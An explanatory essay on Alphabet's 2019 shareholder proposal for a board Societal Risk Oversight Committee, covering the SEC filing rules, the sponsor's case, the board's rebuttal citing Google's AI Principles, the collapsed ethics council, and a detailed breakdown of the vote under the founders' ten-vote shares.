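# The 2019 Alphabet shareholder proposal for a Societal Risk Oversight Committee

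## What did the proposal ask for, and who filed it?

On 19 June 2019, at the annual meeting in Sunnyvale, California, shareholders of Alphabet, Google's parent company, voted on a proposal for the board to create a Societal Risk Oversight Committee, a group of directors who would monitor the effects of the company's products on society. It was Proposal 6 of 16 in Alphabet's *Notice of 2019 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2019), dated 30 April, which listed the items for a vote and gave the board's advice on each. Management submitted three of the items and shareholders submitted the other 13. The board recommended voting against all 13 shareholder items. Proposal 6 failed with about 8.8% of the vote, and none of the other shareholder items passed (Abril, 2019, *Alphabet Executives Confronted By Frustrated Employees at Shareholder Meeting*).

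### How a shareholder proposal reaches the ballot

Under Rule 14a-8 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a shareholder can require a company to print a resolution and an argument for it in the company's proxy statement. The filer must submit the text months ahead. Alphabet set a deadline of 1 January for its 2020 meeting, which it expected to hold around 19 June. The filer must also have owned enough stock for long enough. In *Google Search in China*, the filing letter for another proposal on the 2019 ballot, Brockwell (2018) stated that his firm had held the required amount for more than a year and would keep it until after the meeting. Someone must then present the proposal at the meeting, or no vote takes place.

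A company that wants to keep a resolution off the ballot can argue that it falls under one of the rule's exceptions, such as the one for "ordinary business", the day-to-day matters that belong to management. The company usually asks the SEC's staff whether they would object if it left the resolution out. Amazon did so that same winter over a resolution worded almost identically to Proposal 6, which Alphabet printed. Amazon argued that the resolution concerned its choice of products and technologies. In *Amazon.com, Inc* (2019), a letter of 28 March, SEC staff found some basis for that view and said they would not recommend enforcement action if Amazon omitted it. Such letters are informal, and only a court can settle whether a company must print a proposal.

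Proposal 6 was advisory. It begins "shareholders request", and the board could have ignored even a majority vote. Filers usually accept this limit because US state law has directors run the company, and a resolution that orders them to act is open to legal challenge. The alternative is to propose a binding change to the bylaws, the company's internal rules. According to Proxy Preview's *Board Governance* (2019), a survey of that season's resolutions, Harrington Investments tried this at Goldman Sachs and Bank of America, hoping to add human rights to the directors' duties. Both banks took the matter to the SEC, and Harrington withdrew the proposals.

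Votes at Alphabet also depend on which of the company's three kinds of stock a shareholder owns. Class A and Class B shares vote together, and a proposal needs a majority of the voting power present at the meeting. Voting power is a holder's share of all votes, not of the stock. The counts below are Alphabet's own for 22 April 2019, the date that determined who could vote, and the percentages are calculated from them.

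| Class | Votes per share | Shares outstanding | Share of all stock | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 1 | 299,436,023 | 43.1% | 39.1% |
| Class B | 10 | 46,544,284 | 6.7% | 60.9% |
| Class C | 0 | 348,263,508 | 50.2% | 0% |

Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders of Google, held most of the Class B shares.

### The resolution, clause by clause

A board committee is a small group of directors that the full board assigns to a subject, such as the accounts or executive pay. Its charter is the written statement of its duties, membership and powers. Alphabet's ten directors already had four standing committees: an Audit Committee, an Executive Committee, one for leadership development and pay, and one for nominations and governance. Proposal 6 would have added a fifth. Proxy Preview counted 13 resolutions in early 2019 that sought board oversight of a particular social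 or environmental issue, up from seven at the same point in 2018. The 2019 resolutions included requests for a climate committee at Chevron and a food integrity committee at McDonald's.

The new committee was to consist of "independent directors with relevant experience". Independent directors have no job at the company and no other tie to it that could sway their judgement, so the clause would have excluded Page (then Alphabet's chief executive), Brin (its president) and Sundar Pichai (who ran Google). The resolution did not define relevant experience, but Hermes EOS (2019), a London firm that deals with companies on behalf of institutional shareholders and that backed the proposal, saw a gap in the board's skills. It wanted Alphabet to consider candidates with a background in statistical analysis, neuroscience and the social sciences.

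The committee would mainly conduct an "ongoing review" of how the company set and carried out its policies, "above and beyond legal and regulatory matters". Many shareholder resolutions ask only for a single report, but this review would be permanent. Its scope beyond the law was more important, because a compliance review only checks whether a company is obeying the law, and much of what worried the sponsor may have been legal. For example, a video site can recommend conspiracy theories without breaking any law. The review would assess the "potential societal consequences" of products and services, including harm that had not yet happened.

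The committee "should offer guidance on strategic decisions" as well. It could have advised on what the company chose to build or sell, but management and the full board would not have had to follow its advice.

Finally, the resolution called for a public charter and a public summary of the committee's functions, "as with the other Board committees". It did not call for the committee to publish its findings. The sponsor later argued that a charter would give investors "a contractual level of clarity" about the committee's duties. That is too strong, since a board writes its committees' charters and can rewrite them.

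The sponsor also suggested, only in the supporting statement, that the committee consider setting up an advisory board of outsiders, including ethicists, philosophers, technologists, civil liberties experts and "worker-elected representatives". Shareholders were therefore not strictly voting on this idea. In its later letter to shareholders, the sponsor described a board that combined company leaders with independent experts, and no longer mentioned representatives elected by workers. By then Google had set up its own outside ethics council and dissolved it in less than two weeks.

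### Where AI comes in

The resolution and its supporting statement refer to technologies, products and services, and neither uses the terms "AI" or "algorithm". The supporting statement lists the harms of a search and video company: false information, the organising of violence, exploitation, bullying, hate, extremism, and the risk to privacy from the unprecedented amount of user data Alphabet had gathered. The sponsor supported the proposal by quoting Brin's 2017 letter to shareholders, which said the company was on a path it "must tread with deep responsibility, care, and humility".

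Both the board and the sponsor brought up AI. In its printed reply, the board pointed to the AI Principles, Google's June 2018 rules for developing and using AI. The sponsor discussed AI in a solicitation letter, filed with the SEC to urge other shareholders to vote for the proposal. Loring, Wolcott & Coolidge's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2019) lists bias built by accident into AI systems first among well-known risks. The firm then raised the growing reliance of governments and armies on AI, followed by self-driving cars.

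The letter's most precise point about AI concerns Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving vehicle subsidiary and a sister company of Google. Waymo had published a safety report, but Loring, Wolcott & Coolidge found little in it about who oversaw the ethical choices built into the driving system. Google's AI Principles did not appear to apply to Waymo either. If that reading was right, Alphabet had written AI rules for Google but not for Waymo, whose product could kill people. Only a body at the parent company could close such a gap, which is a better argument for a board committee than the letter's general opening remarks about Alphabet's size.

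Hermes EOS presented its support for Proposal 6 as part of a campaign for responsible AI, but the resolution itself would have covered everything Alphabet made, not just AI.

### The sponsor

Loring, Wolcott & Coolidge Fiduciary Advisors, of Boston, identified itself as the sponsor of Proposal 6 in a solicitation letter, where it wrote of its intent "in filing this proposal". It described itself as a long-term shareholder that meant to keep its stake for many years. Alphabet did not name the filers of any shareholder proposal in its proxy statement, but offered to identify them to anyone who asked.

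The firm manages other people's money and can file resolutions in a client's name. SEC correspondence shows that its Sustainability Group submitted the twin resolution at Amazon on behalf of a single shareholder, the W. Andrew Mims Trust. There is no record of whether the Alphabet resolution was also filed for a client trust. A year later, Larisa Ruoff of the Sustainability Group was among the lead filers of a follow-up resolution at Alphabet, ICCR's *Human Rights Risk Committee of the Board*.

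No known public record names a co-filer for Proposal 6. The supporting statement's plural "Proponents" is weak evidence of several filers, because the Amazon text also uses the plural and the trust was its only proponent. The Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR) is a coalition of investors who file resolutions on social questions. Its *2019 Proxy Resolutions and Voting Guide* (2019) lists the Amazon resolution among those its members had filed, but not the Alphabet one. ICCR's *Shareholders to Present Slate of Proposals at 6/19 Annual Meeting of Alphabet* (2019), a press release issued two days before the meeting, announced that institutions had filed 11 of the 13 shareholder proposals, independently and without coordinating their votes. It names the filers of several proposals, but none for Proposal 6.

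There is also no record of who formally presented the item at the meeting. Christine Chow of Hermes EOS, whose clients together had more than $5.7 billion invested in Alphabet, announced beforehand that she would speak in support of it. *Strategy, risk and communication* (2020), Hermes EOS's later account of its dealings with Alphabet, confirmed that the firm had supported the proposal and had raised AI governance with executives and directors in the question session. The firm claimed to have helped file only the 2020 resolution, so it was probably not a co-filer in 2019.

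### The business case

Loring, Wolcott & Coolidge granted that society's interests would sometimes conflict with Alphabet's short-term profits, but it argued for the committee on the grounds that ignoring societal harm would cost shareholders money in the long run. It saw four ways this could happen.

The firm discussed advertising first because ads brought in over 85% of Alphabet's revenue. In February 2019, AT&T, Kellogg, Nestlé, Disney and several smaller brands paused advertising on Google's YouTube over concerns that people were using the site to form child exploitation networks. The firm also cited a Bloomberg investigation published that April, in which more than twenty current and recent YouTube staff said leaders were unable or unwilling to act on internal warnings about toxic videos for fear of reducing viewing time.

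The second cost was in recruiting and keeping staff. Thousands of employees had protested in the previous year against projects they thought conflicted with the company's principles, and the firm picked out two. One was support for "weapons technologies" for the US Department of Defense. The letter never names Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that applied AI to drone footage, but a footnote cites a news report of Google employees resigning over the Pentagon contract. The other was a censored search engine for China, known inside Google as Project Dragonfly. Proposal 11 in Alphabet's proxy statement, whose filers wanted an employee on the board, gave more detail on both. It said that staff had petitioned against Maven in June 2018, that several had resigned, and that Google had then decided not to renew the contract. In November 2018 employees published an open letter asking executives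 to drop Dragonfly.

On regulation, the firm cited the $57 million fine Google received in January 2019 under the European Union's data protection law for failing to disclose properly how it gathered data. The firm conceded that such fines were not yet significant for a company of Alphabet's size, and put more emphasis on the ruling's challenge to Google's business of using people's data to target advertisements. It also cited an April 2019 New York Times report on Sensorvault, a Google database of phone locations that police were using in investigations. Within weeks of the report, members of both parties on a House of Representatives committee had written to Pichai for an explanation.

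Finally, the firm argued that investors had begun to expect boards to answer for such matters. It quoted a white paper on responsible AI from Hermes, an article by Robert Wilson of MFS Investment Management on the role of independent directors in technology ethics, and the 2018 report of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. All three called for stronger accountability inside companies, though only the two investors wrote specifically about boards.

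These episodes show that Alphabet had trouble with advertisers, staff and regulators, but they show much less about its board. The firm that filed the proposal wrote that it "remains unclear" whether the YouTube warnings had reached the directors before the crisis. An outside shareholder cannot read board minutes, so the firm could hardly have said more. It had found a lack of disclosure, which may or may not have gone with a lack of oversight. It did not estimate the losses it feared, or give an example of a board committee elsewhere that had prevented this sort of trouble. It also accepted that a committee would neither remove the ethical dilemmas nor eliminate all the business risks.

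The firm also told shareholders that it was taking no position on "any specific ethical question or social policy issue" and was not recommending how Alphabet should handle any particular technology or relationship. An investor could support Proposal 6 while approving of military contracts or a return to China. This neutrality could broaden the proposal's appeal, but it may have weakened its case under the SEC's rule. The sponsor's lawyer had given much the same assurance in the Amazon case, and SEC staff let Amazon omit that resolution because they found that it didn't focus on an issue beyond ordinary business.

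## Why did the board oppose it, and did its answer meet the request?

In its reply, printed directly below the resolution, Alphabet's board accepted that the company's businesses affect society and that directors should oversee those effects. But it said directors already did so, and that a separate committee would therefore bring "a duplication of efforts with no incremental benefit" to shareholders or anyone else.

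### The board's case

The board first pointed to Alphabet's governance guidelines, under which the full board oversees strategic, financial and execution risks, including product innovation and policy matters. On this view, every director was already responsible for the effects of a search engine or video site on society, because those effects follow from the company's strategy and products.

As examples, the board said the Audit Committee had considered content quality, election interference, sustainability and Grow with Google, a free training programme for job seekers and small businesses. The committee on leadership and pay had considered gender pay equity. The board also cited Google's AI Principles and its formal structure for reviewing new projects. The board and each committee could also hire outside advisers at Alphabet's expense without asking management.

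The board's case is reasonable, because a new committee would have had to take subjects away from the existing bodies or duplicate their work. The board could have added that its independent directors already met without management at every regular board meeting, so they could discuss such matters without Page, Brin or Pichai present.

The board's evidence was mostly about Google's managers. The board linked to five public documents on misinformation and elections, including a white paper and testimony by Google's chief lawyer. It did not say how often the Audit Committee had discussed these subjects, or whether the discussions had changed anything. It offered even less evidence on AI. It named no committee that had considered the subject, and did not say that directors received reports from the people who applied the AI Principles.

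### The sponsor's reply

Loring, Wolcott & Coolidge replied in its solicitation letter that Google's AI Principles did not clearly cover Waymo. The board's wording supports this point. The board wrote that the review structure assessed "Google's new projects, products and deals", and Alphabet's proxy statement defines "Google" as the subsidiary Google LLC. In the same document, Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, told shareholders that Waymo was already on the road in Phoenix and that Wing, Alphabet's drone business, had just won federal approval to deliver goods. Neither he nor the board mentioned comparable rules for either company.

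The firm also complained that investors could not tell who sat on the internal review bodies, how the bodies related to one another, or whether their concerns reached the directors. The board had partly answered this by listing the reviewers' professions and linking to a longer description. It did not say whether the concerns reached the directors, which was the proposal's central question.

The complaint about "monitoring" is weaker. One paragraph of Hennessy's letter was headed "Ongoing Monitoring of Societal Impact". The firm welcomed this but wanted the board to play "a more active oversight role". Much of the difference is in the wording, since the proposed committee would also have spent most of its time reviewing policies, and Hennessy wrote that the board already scrutinised them. But the committee would also have offered guidance on strategic decisions, and Hennessy's paragraph gives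 no example of the board doing so, only examples of Google's actions.

### Who was responsible for what

Alphabet's proxy statement also set out how the board divided its risk duties, which allows a check on the claim of duplication.

| Body | Main risks it oversaw in 2019 |
|---|---|
| Full board | Business strategy, product innovation, policy matters, major litigation and regulation, acquisitions, data privacy and cybersecurity, and other matters that could materially affect finances, operations, prospects or reputation |
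| Audit Committee | Financial reporting, tax, accounting, investments, legal compliance, mergers, and operational infrastructure, including security, data privacy and cybersecurity |
| Leadership Development and Compensation Committee | Leadership assessment, management succession and executive pay |
| Nominating and Corporate Governance Committee | Director and management succession, corporate governance and the board's effectiveness |

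Societal impact is not named, but much of it would fit under policy matters or reputation, which supports the board's claim that it already covered the subject. However, these are risks to Alphabet. If a product harmed other people at no cost to the company, it is not clear that any of these bodies would have had to examine it. The sponsor's own argument that such harm would eventually cost shareholders money makes this gap smaller.

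The board's examples did not fit the table well. Content quality and election interference look like policy matters, which belonged to the full board, yet the board said the Audit Committee had considered them. The committee's charter allowed this, since it had the committee discuss any major risk exposure with management. That flexibility made the board less likely to miss a subject, but it also meant that investors could not learn from the table which directors were dealing with election interference. A public charter for a new committee would have made that clear.

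Alphabet did not always avoid duplication. It listed data privacy and cybersecurity under both the full board and the Audit Committee, presumably so that a smaller group could study them in detail while the whole board stayed responsible. The sponsor asked for much the same arrangement for societal harm.

The Audit Committee also had limited time. Its three members met six times in 2018, and their main job was to oversee the accounts. Loring, Wolcott & Coolidge argued that societal questions were "both deeper and broader" than the committee's remit and doubted that the board had enough expertise in ethics. The committee's members were a former finance chief of Pixar, a former head of Ford, and the head of the financial firm TIAA, who had also been vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve. They were well qualified to oversee accounts, but none of the qualifications Alphabet listed for them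 concerned the social effects of technology.

### The AI Principles and the reviews behind them

Google set seven objectives for its AI in the June 2018 post that announced its AI Principles. The AI should be socially beneficial, avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, be built and tested for safety, be accountable to people, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards, and be available for uses that fit the principles.

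Google also listed four kinds of AI application it would not pursue:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights

These limits left room for judgement. Google said it would still proceed with a technology that carried a material risk of harm if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. It would also keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

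The board gave shareholders the seven objectives but left out the four prohibitions, although a ban on weapons is easier for an outsider to check than a promise to be socially beneficial. It also repeated almost word for word a sentence from Google's post about the principles governing its research and product development, but changed "will actively govern" to "actively govern."

The change had some basis. The board cited a progress post that Google published six months after the principles came out. In it, Google described three groups of reviewers. A responsible innovation team made the initial assessments, senior specialists from across Alphabet supplied technical expertise, and a council of senior executives handled the hardest cases. They had completed more than 100 reviews. Most projects fitted the principles, but Google had changed some research on visual speech recognition to limit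 misuse and held back a general-purpose facial recognition service that other companies could have built into their own products.

Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, an undated one-page outline, compares the review method to case law. Any team could ask for advice, and reviewers also selected new research papers and product ideas for review. They weighed likely benefits and harms, consulted specialists and applied earlier decisions as precedents. They could then approve the project, reject it or recommend changes.

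Later decisions suggest that the reviews could lead Google to turn down business. According to Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update*, a committee in its cloud division decided in 2019 not to pursue a product for judging creditworthiness because it could have disadvantaged people by race or gender. The division later paused all custom AI work of that kind. In 2021 the executive council let research on large language models continue "cautiously", but required a full review before any launch.

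This record is the best support for the board's view that the company took such questions seriously, but it is weaker evidence that the board was overseeing them. Google's 2021 diagram of the process has the council of executives at the top and does not include Alphabet's board. The people deciding whether a product was acceptable worked for the company that wanted to sell it. A committee of independent directors could have checked their decisions from outside management.

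### The advisory council that never met

Google's progress post had also promised an external advisory group. On 26 March 2019 Google's head of global affairs announced one, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) named eight members, including a philosopher, a privacy researcher, a former US deputy secretary of state and the head of a drone company. The council was to meet four times that year to discuss questions such as facial recognition and fairness, and Google planned to publish a summary.

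Within a week one person had declined the invitation, Time reported, and Google staff were petitioning to remove another, Kay Coles James. She was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and the petitioners objected to her positions on gay and transgender people. Nearly 2,500 employees signed, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*. On 4 April Google ended the council, and Walker added a note to his post saying that it could not function as intended "in the current environment" and that the company was "going back to the drawing board".

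The council never met. Bryson, one of its members, wrote in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* (2019) that it was due to spend a whole day testing a face recognition policy Google had drafted internally. She understood that Google had picked people who would be forceful and critical but willing to change their minds.

Other specialists whom MIT Technology Review consulted thought the body was poorly designed, regardless of who sat on it. Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University doubted that four meetings a year could change the direction of research or products. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness said such a body needed the authority to refuse projects. Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute wanted companies to publish how they chose members and what those members were responsible for.

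Loring, Wolcott & Coolidge cited the episode as evidence that Alphabet's existing systems were inadequate and that the board should take the lead. The board's statement, published 26 days after the council closed, did not mention the episode. It linked to the progress post that had promised an outside group, so a shareholder who followed the link would have read about a safeguard that no longer existed.

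Still, the council's collapse is only indirect evidence about the board. Google's management created the council to advise Google, and there is no public sign that Alphabet's directors chose its members or were supposed to receive its advice. The managers misjudged how their own staff would react and had no replacement ready. The collapse also somewhat weakens the sponsor's case, because the sponsor wanted its committee to consider setting up an outside advisory board. A dispute over members could have broken up that board too. The committee itself would have been less vulnerable to such a dispute, since its members would already have been directors elected by shareholders.

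### How Google changed the principles

On 4 February 2025, Google replaced the AI Principles that the board had relied on with three broad commitments: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and "collaborative progress". Love, Solon and Alba (2025) reported in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* that the passage on applications Google would not pursue had disappeared. In *Responsible AI*, the post announcing the change, Google kept a commitment to international law and human rights and a promise to weigh benefits against risks, but it dropped the specific pledges on weapons and surveillance.

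Google justified the decision by saying that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that governments and standards bodies had published their own frameworks, and that there was now a global competition in which it believed democracies should lead. It presented the decision as its own and did not mention Alphabet's board.

The review structure had also changed. In early 2024 Jen Gennai, who founded and led the responsible innovation team, left it, and 90% of its staff moved to the trust and safety department, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reported that a Google spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form. Reviews did continue, and Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) describes set requirements for each launch and executives who examine test results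 before approving it. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a council on the long-term effects of advanced AI that includes Alphabet directors.

Google was turning down products because of the principles in 2019, so the 2025 revision does not prove they were meaningless then. But they were a policy that management could withdraw, and the board had cited them to shareholders as a reason not to create a committee. A committee might have approved the same revision, but shareholders would have known which directors to ask about it.

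### A committee or the full board?

Neither side offered evidence that companies do better with one arrangement than the other, so the choice depends on general arguments. A dedicated committee has time for detail, can recruit directors who know the subject, and makes particular people accountable. But the full board makes the strategic decisions, and other directors may stop paying attention to a subject once a committee has it. The proposed committee would also have excluded the three executives on Alphabet's board, who had the most power to change a product. This would have made the committee more independent, but it would still have had to persuade those executives to follow its advice.

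On balance, the board had a fair argument against a fifth committee but responded poorly to the concern behind the request. Its claim of duplication is plausible for misinformation and elections, because it could name a committee that had done some work on them. For AI, and for the Alphabet companies outside Google, it identified nothing at board level that a new committee would duplicate. The board could more simply have written societal impact into the Audit Committee's charter and made clear that this covered every Alphabet company. It did not offer to do so or explain why that would be unnecessary.

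## How did the vote come out, and did the founders' shares decide it?

Proposal 6 lost by 598,089,219 votes to 57,757,560. Page and Brin held enough votes to defeat it by themselves, but most of the other votes did not support it either.

Abril reported that employees at the meeting challenged executives about sexual harassment, employment practices and the censored search engine for China. One of them, Max Kapczynski of Verily, Alphabet's life sciences company, objected that Alphabet staff outside Google could still be forced to settle disputes in private arbitration. He wanted the same standards in every Alphabet company. The sponsor of Proposal 6 had made a similar complaint about the AI Principles. Page did not attend, which one shareholder called a disgrace. Pichai took questions with Alphabet's finance chief, Ruth Porat, and Google's head of global affairs, Kent Walker. According to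 CRN's *Google Shareholders Reject Proposal To Break Up Company*, Walker told the meeting that Google had no plans to offer a search engine in China.

All 13 printed shareholder proposals failed. So did a proposal about Alphabet's compliance with US sanctions, which a shareholder presented from the floor and which received 139 votes. Most shareholders vote in advance by authorising a few named executives to cast their votes, and this proposal was not among the items listed for them to mark. The executives had announced that they would use their discretion to vote against it.

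### How Alphabet counted the votes

Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2019), filed with the SEC two days after the meeting, gives the final vote count for Proposal 6.

| Vote | Number | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| For | 57,757,560 | Counted in favour |
| Against | 598,089,219 | Counted against |
| Abstain | 3,853,935 | Same effect as a vote against |
| Broker non-votes | 37,722,293 | Left out |

A proposal needed a majority of the voting power present, so an abstention had the same effect as a vote against. A broker non-vote is a share present at the meeting through a broker who could not vote it on a particular item without the owner's instructions. Alphabet left these shares out of the calculation for each proposal but counted them towards the minimum attendance for a valid meeting.

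That leaves 659,700,714 votes, of which 8.8% were in favour. Proposal 6 needed 329,850,358 to pass. Even if every broker non-vote had been a vote in favour, the proposal would have reached only 13.7%.

The votes against the proposal probably included some from shareholders with no firm view. If a shareholder returned a signed voting card without marking a choice, Alphabet's representatives voted those shares against the proposal, as the board recommended. Alphabet did not report how many shares were voted this way.

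### How much power the founders had

At ten votes a share, the Class B stock carried 465,442,840 of Alphabet's 764,878,863 votes.

Page owned 19,952,558 Class B shares, which gave him 199,525,580 votes. Brin owned 19,236,666, which gave him 192,366,660. Neither had a majority alone, but together they had 391,892,240 votes, or 51.2% of the total. (CRN put it at 51.3%, the sum of the two rounded percentages in Alphabet's proxy statement.) The next largest holder of Class B shares was Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, with 5.3% of the votes.

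The other shareholders held 372,986,623 votes, or 48.8% of the total, so the founders could have defeated Proposal 6 even if everyone else had voted for it. Turnout was below 100%, so the founders' voting power was equal to 59.4% of the votes counted on the proposal.

The proposal would have failed even if the founders had attended and abstained. If they had withheld their shares from the meeting altogether, the meeting would not have been valid, because Alphabet required holders of a majority of all voting power to be present or represented.

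Alphabet does not publish votes by class or by holder, but the totals show that both founders voted at least some of their shares against the proposal. Of the 598,089,219 votes against, everyone other than the founders could have cast at most 372,986,623. Page and Brin therefore cast at least 225,102,596, which is more than either man had on his own.

### Would it have passed without them?

Removing every Class B vote, including those of holders other than the founders, tests whether the founders' shares decided the result. At most 465,442,840 of the 659,700,714 votes counted on Proposal 6 could have come from Class B shares, so at least 194,257,874 came from Class A shares. Even if every vote in favour came from Class A, support among Class A votes was at most 29.7%.

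This figure is a maximum because it assumes that every Class B holder voted against the proposal. If any of them voted for it, fewer of the 57,757,560 supporting votes came from Class A. If some of them did not vote, more of the votes counted came from Class A, so the same number of supporting votes would be a smaller share of the Class A total.

Excluding abstentions makes little difference. Even if all of them came from Class A shares, at most 30.3% of the Class A votes cast for or against the proposal supported it.

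If both founders voted all their shares against Proposal 6, 21.6% of the remaining votes supported it. This is lower than the ceiling because the remaining votes include those of other Class B holders, such as Schmidt.

The founders' shares were enough to defeat the proposal, but it also lacked majority support among the other shareholders. Some of those investors may have seen little reason to study a proposal that could not pass, and might have looked at it more favourably if their votes had mattered. But they faced the same odds on every other item that day, and still gave a few of those items large majorities.

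### The rest of the ballot

Many large investors own shares in thousands of companies and pay proxy advisers, such as Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, to recommend how to vote at each meeting. The week before the meeting, Hodgson reported each firm's advice in *Google's baker's dozen of shareholder resolutions*. The last column of the table assumes that the founders voted all their shares against every proposal.

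| Shareholder proposal | ISS | Glass Lewis | Support | Support without the founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote to elect directors | For | For | 30.3% | 75% |
| Equal voting | For | For | 30.0% | 74% |
| Pay clawback | For, if amended | For | 24.6% | 61% |
| Sexual harassment report | For | For | 17.5% | 43% |
| Employment practices | For | For | 12.4% | 30% |
| Gender pay report | For | Against | 11.1% | 27% |
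| Sustainability metrics | For | Against | 9.7% | 24% |
| **Societal Risk Oversight Committee** | For | Against | 8.8% | 22% |
| Content governance report | Against | For | 6.8% | 17% |
| Simple majority vote | Against | Against | 6.8% | 17% |
| Google Search in China | Against | Against | 2.2% | 5% |
| Employee on the board | Against | Against | 1.8% | 4% |
| Strategic alternatives, such as a break-up | Against | Against | 0.5% | 1% |

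On that assumption, the founders' votes reversed the majority on the top three items. The first concerned how Alphabet elected directors. In 2019 there were ten nominees for ten seats, and the ten with the most votes won, so a director could keep a seat with very few votes. The equal voting proposal would have given every share one vote, and the clawback proposal would have let Alphabet recover pay from executives.

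The assumption cannot hold for every Class B holder. Class B shares carried 465,442,840 votes, but only 460,834,473 votes were cast against equal voting, so holders of at least 4.6 million Class B votes must have supported it, abstained or not voted on it. Still, the majorities of 74% and 75% are too large for a few dissenting insiders to explain.

### Why other shareholders did not support Proposal 6

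ISS recommended voting for Proposal 6, but Glass Lewis opposed it. The proposal received less support than any other item ISS recommended, including those that both firms backed.

Hodgson called the ISS recommendation very unusual, because the firm typically leaves such decisions to the board. ISS made an exception because the advisory council Google set up lacked adequate skills and then fell apart, and because ISS judged that the full board was not overseeing risk effectively. The second reason matters more, because it contradicts the board's main argument that directors already oversaw the subject. Hodgson did not report why Glass Lewis disagreed.

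Advisers and investors may have reached the same conclusions independently, so the match between the advice and the results does not prove that the advisers influenced the votes. But a proposal on which the two firms disagreed started with a disadvantage among investors who follow their advice closely.

The voting records of individual funds suggest another explanation. BlackRock's *Form N-PX Report* shows that one of its exchange-traded funds voted against Proposal 6 and for only three of the 13 shareholder items: equal voting, the majority vote for directors and the clawback. The fund also withheld its vote from Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy. The American Balanced Fund, a large US mutual fund, voted against Proposal 6 and the clawback but supported equal voting, the majority vote for directors and the simple majority vote, according to its *Annual Report of Proxy Voting Record of Registered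 Management Investment Company*.

Both funds departed from the board, which had opposed all 13 items, by voting for more shareholder power. But both rejected the proposals on social questions, including the reports on sexual harassment, gender pay and content governance. They may have thought directors should decide whether to create a new committee, which is ISS's usual view.

Two funds are a small sample, and other funds run by the same managers could have voted differently. But these managers are large enough that how they usually vote matters. BlackRock as a whole owned 18.8 million Class A shares and had sole power to vote 16.2 million of them. Vanguard owned 21.9 million and Fidelity 16.1 million. Together, the three firms owned almost as many Class A shares as there were votes for Proposal 6. A sponsor had little chance of winning a majority of Class A without the support of managers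 like these.

### The dispute over the share structure

NorthStar Asset Management, an investment firm, filed the equal voting proposal and asked the board to take all practicable steps towards one vote per share by gradually phasing out the extra Class B votes.

In its supporting statement in Alphabet's proxy, NorthStar complained that Page and Brin controlled over 51% of the votes while owning less than 13% of the stock, so other shareholders could not hold management to account. Its best example was the 2012 vote to create non-voting Class C shares. According to the statement, more than 85% of outside shareholders voted against the proposal, but the insiders' ten-vote shares carried it. NorthStar also cited the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large shareholders and wanted companies to phase out unequal voting structures in seven years. An international governance group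 supported a limit of seven years after a company went public. Google went public in 2004, so its founders would have lost their extra votes by 2011 under that limit.

Mari Schwartzer of NorthStar told ICCR that the number of shareholder proposals in 2019 was a sign of frustration. Investors who could not win a vote had to use the ballot to express their discontent.

The board replied that the structure had let the company plan for the long term. Page and Brin had told investors in 2004 that they were designing it for stability and that buying the stock was an unusual long-term bet on the team. Every buyer of Class A or Class C shares could read about the structure in the company's filings, and the board believed that many bought because of it. It credited much of Alphabet's success to the founders' leadership. It added that Hennessy, whom the company had appointed as independent chairman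 in January 2018, and the other independent directors held Page and Brin to account.

The board's best argument is that buyers were informed. Nobody had to buy Alphabet stock, and those who did had made a great deal of money under the founders' control. The argument is weaker for 2012, when existing shareholders had to accept a change that most outsiders had opposed. The board noted that holders of a majority of the votes had approved Class C, but this does not answer the complaint about who held those votes.

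The argument about independent directors is weaker. Page and Brin held most of the votes in every board election, so the directors supervising them needed their support to keep their seats. Hennessy and the other directors may well have challenged the founders in private, but if they did not, other shareholders could not replace them.

Proposal 6's committee would have consisted of independent directors, and the founders would still have had a majority of the votes when those directors stood for re-election. The committee could have reviewed the company's products more closely, but it could not have been as independent of the founders as a committee at a company with equal voting.

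### Equal voting since 2019

Saldanha (2020), in *Human Rights on the Ballot at Google*, reported that the equal voting proposal received 29% in 2017, 29% in 2018 and 30% in 2019, the highest support for any proposal in each of those years. That ranking is wrong for 2019, when the proposal to elect directors by majority vote did slightly better. According to Saldanha, shareholders file proposals that cannot pass because a large minority vote gives management a reason to negotiate.

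In 2019, shareholders rejected a majority standard for electing directors, but Alphabet had adopted one by 2026. A director who fails to win a majority must now offer to resign. The change did not threaten the founders, who can provide that majority themselves. Giving all shares equal votes would end the founders' control of the company, and Alphabet has continued to oppose it.

Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) lists Page's voting power as 27.4% and Brin's as 25.3%, or 52.7% together. This is slightly more than they held in 2019, although neither has been an Alphabet executive since December of that year. Their stepping down as executives weakens the part of the board's defence that relied on their leadership, but both were still directors in 2026.

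At the meeting on 5 June 2026, the proposal for equal voting received 31.1% of the vote, up from 30.6% a year earlier and more than any other shareholder proposal. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the results, estimated that support was 95.9% without the Class B votes. The proposal's sponsors used a similar method to claim 98% support for 2025. Their text is reproduced in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, an entry in an investor network's database.

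Both figures assume that every Class B holder voted against equal voting, so they are better read as upper limits. The same method would give an impossible 102% support for 2019. Removing only the founders' votes is safer, and gives support of about 79% in 2026, compared with 74% in 2019.

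## Did Alphabet's board later take on oversight of societal risk?

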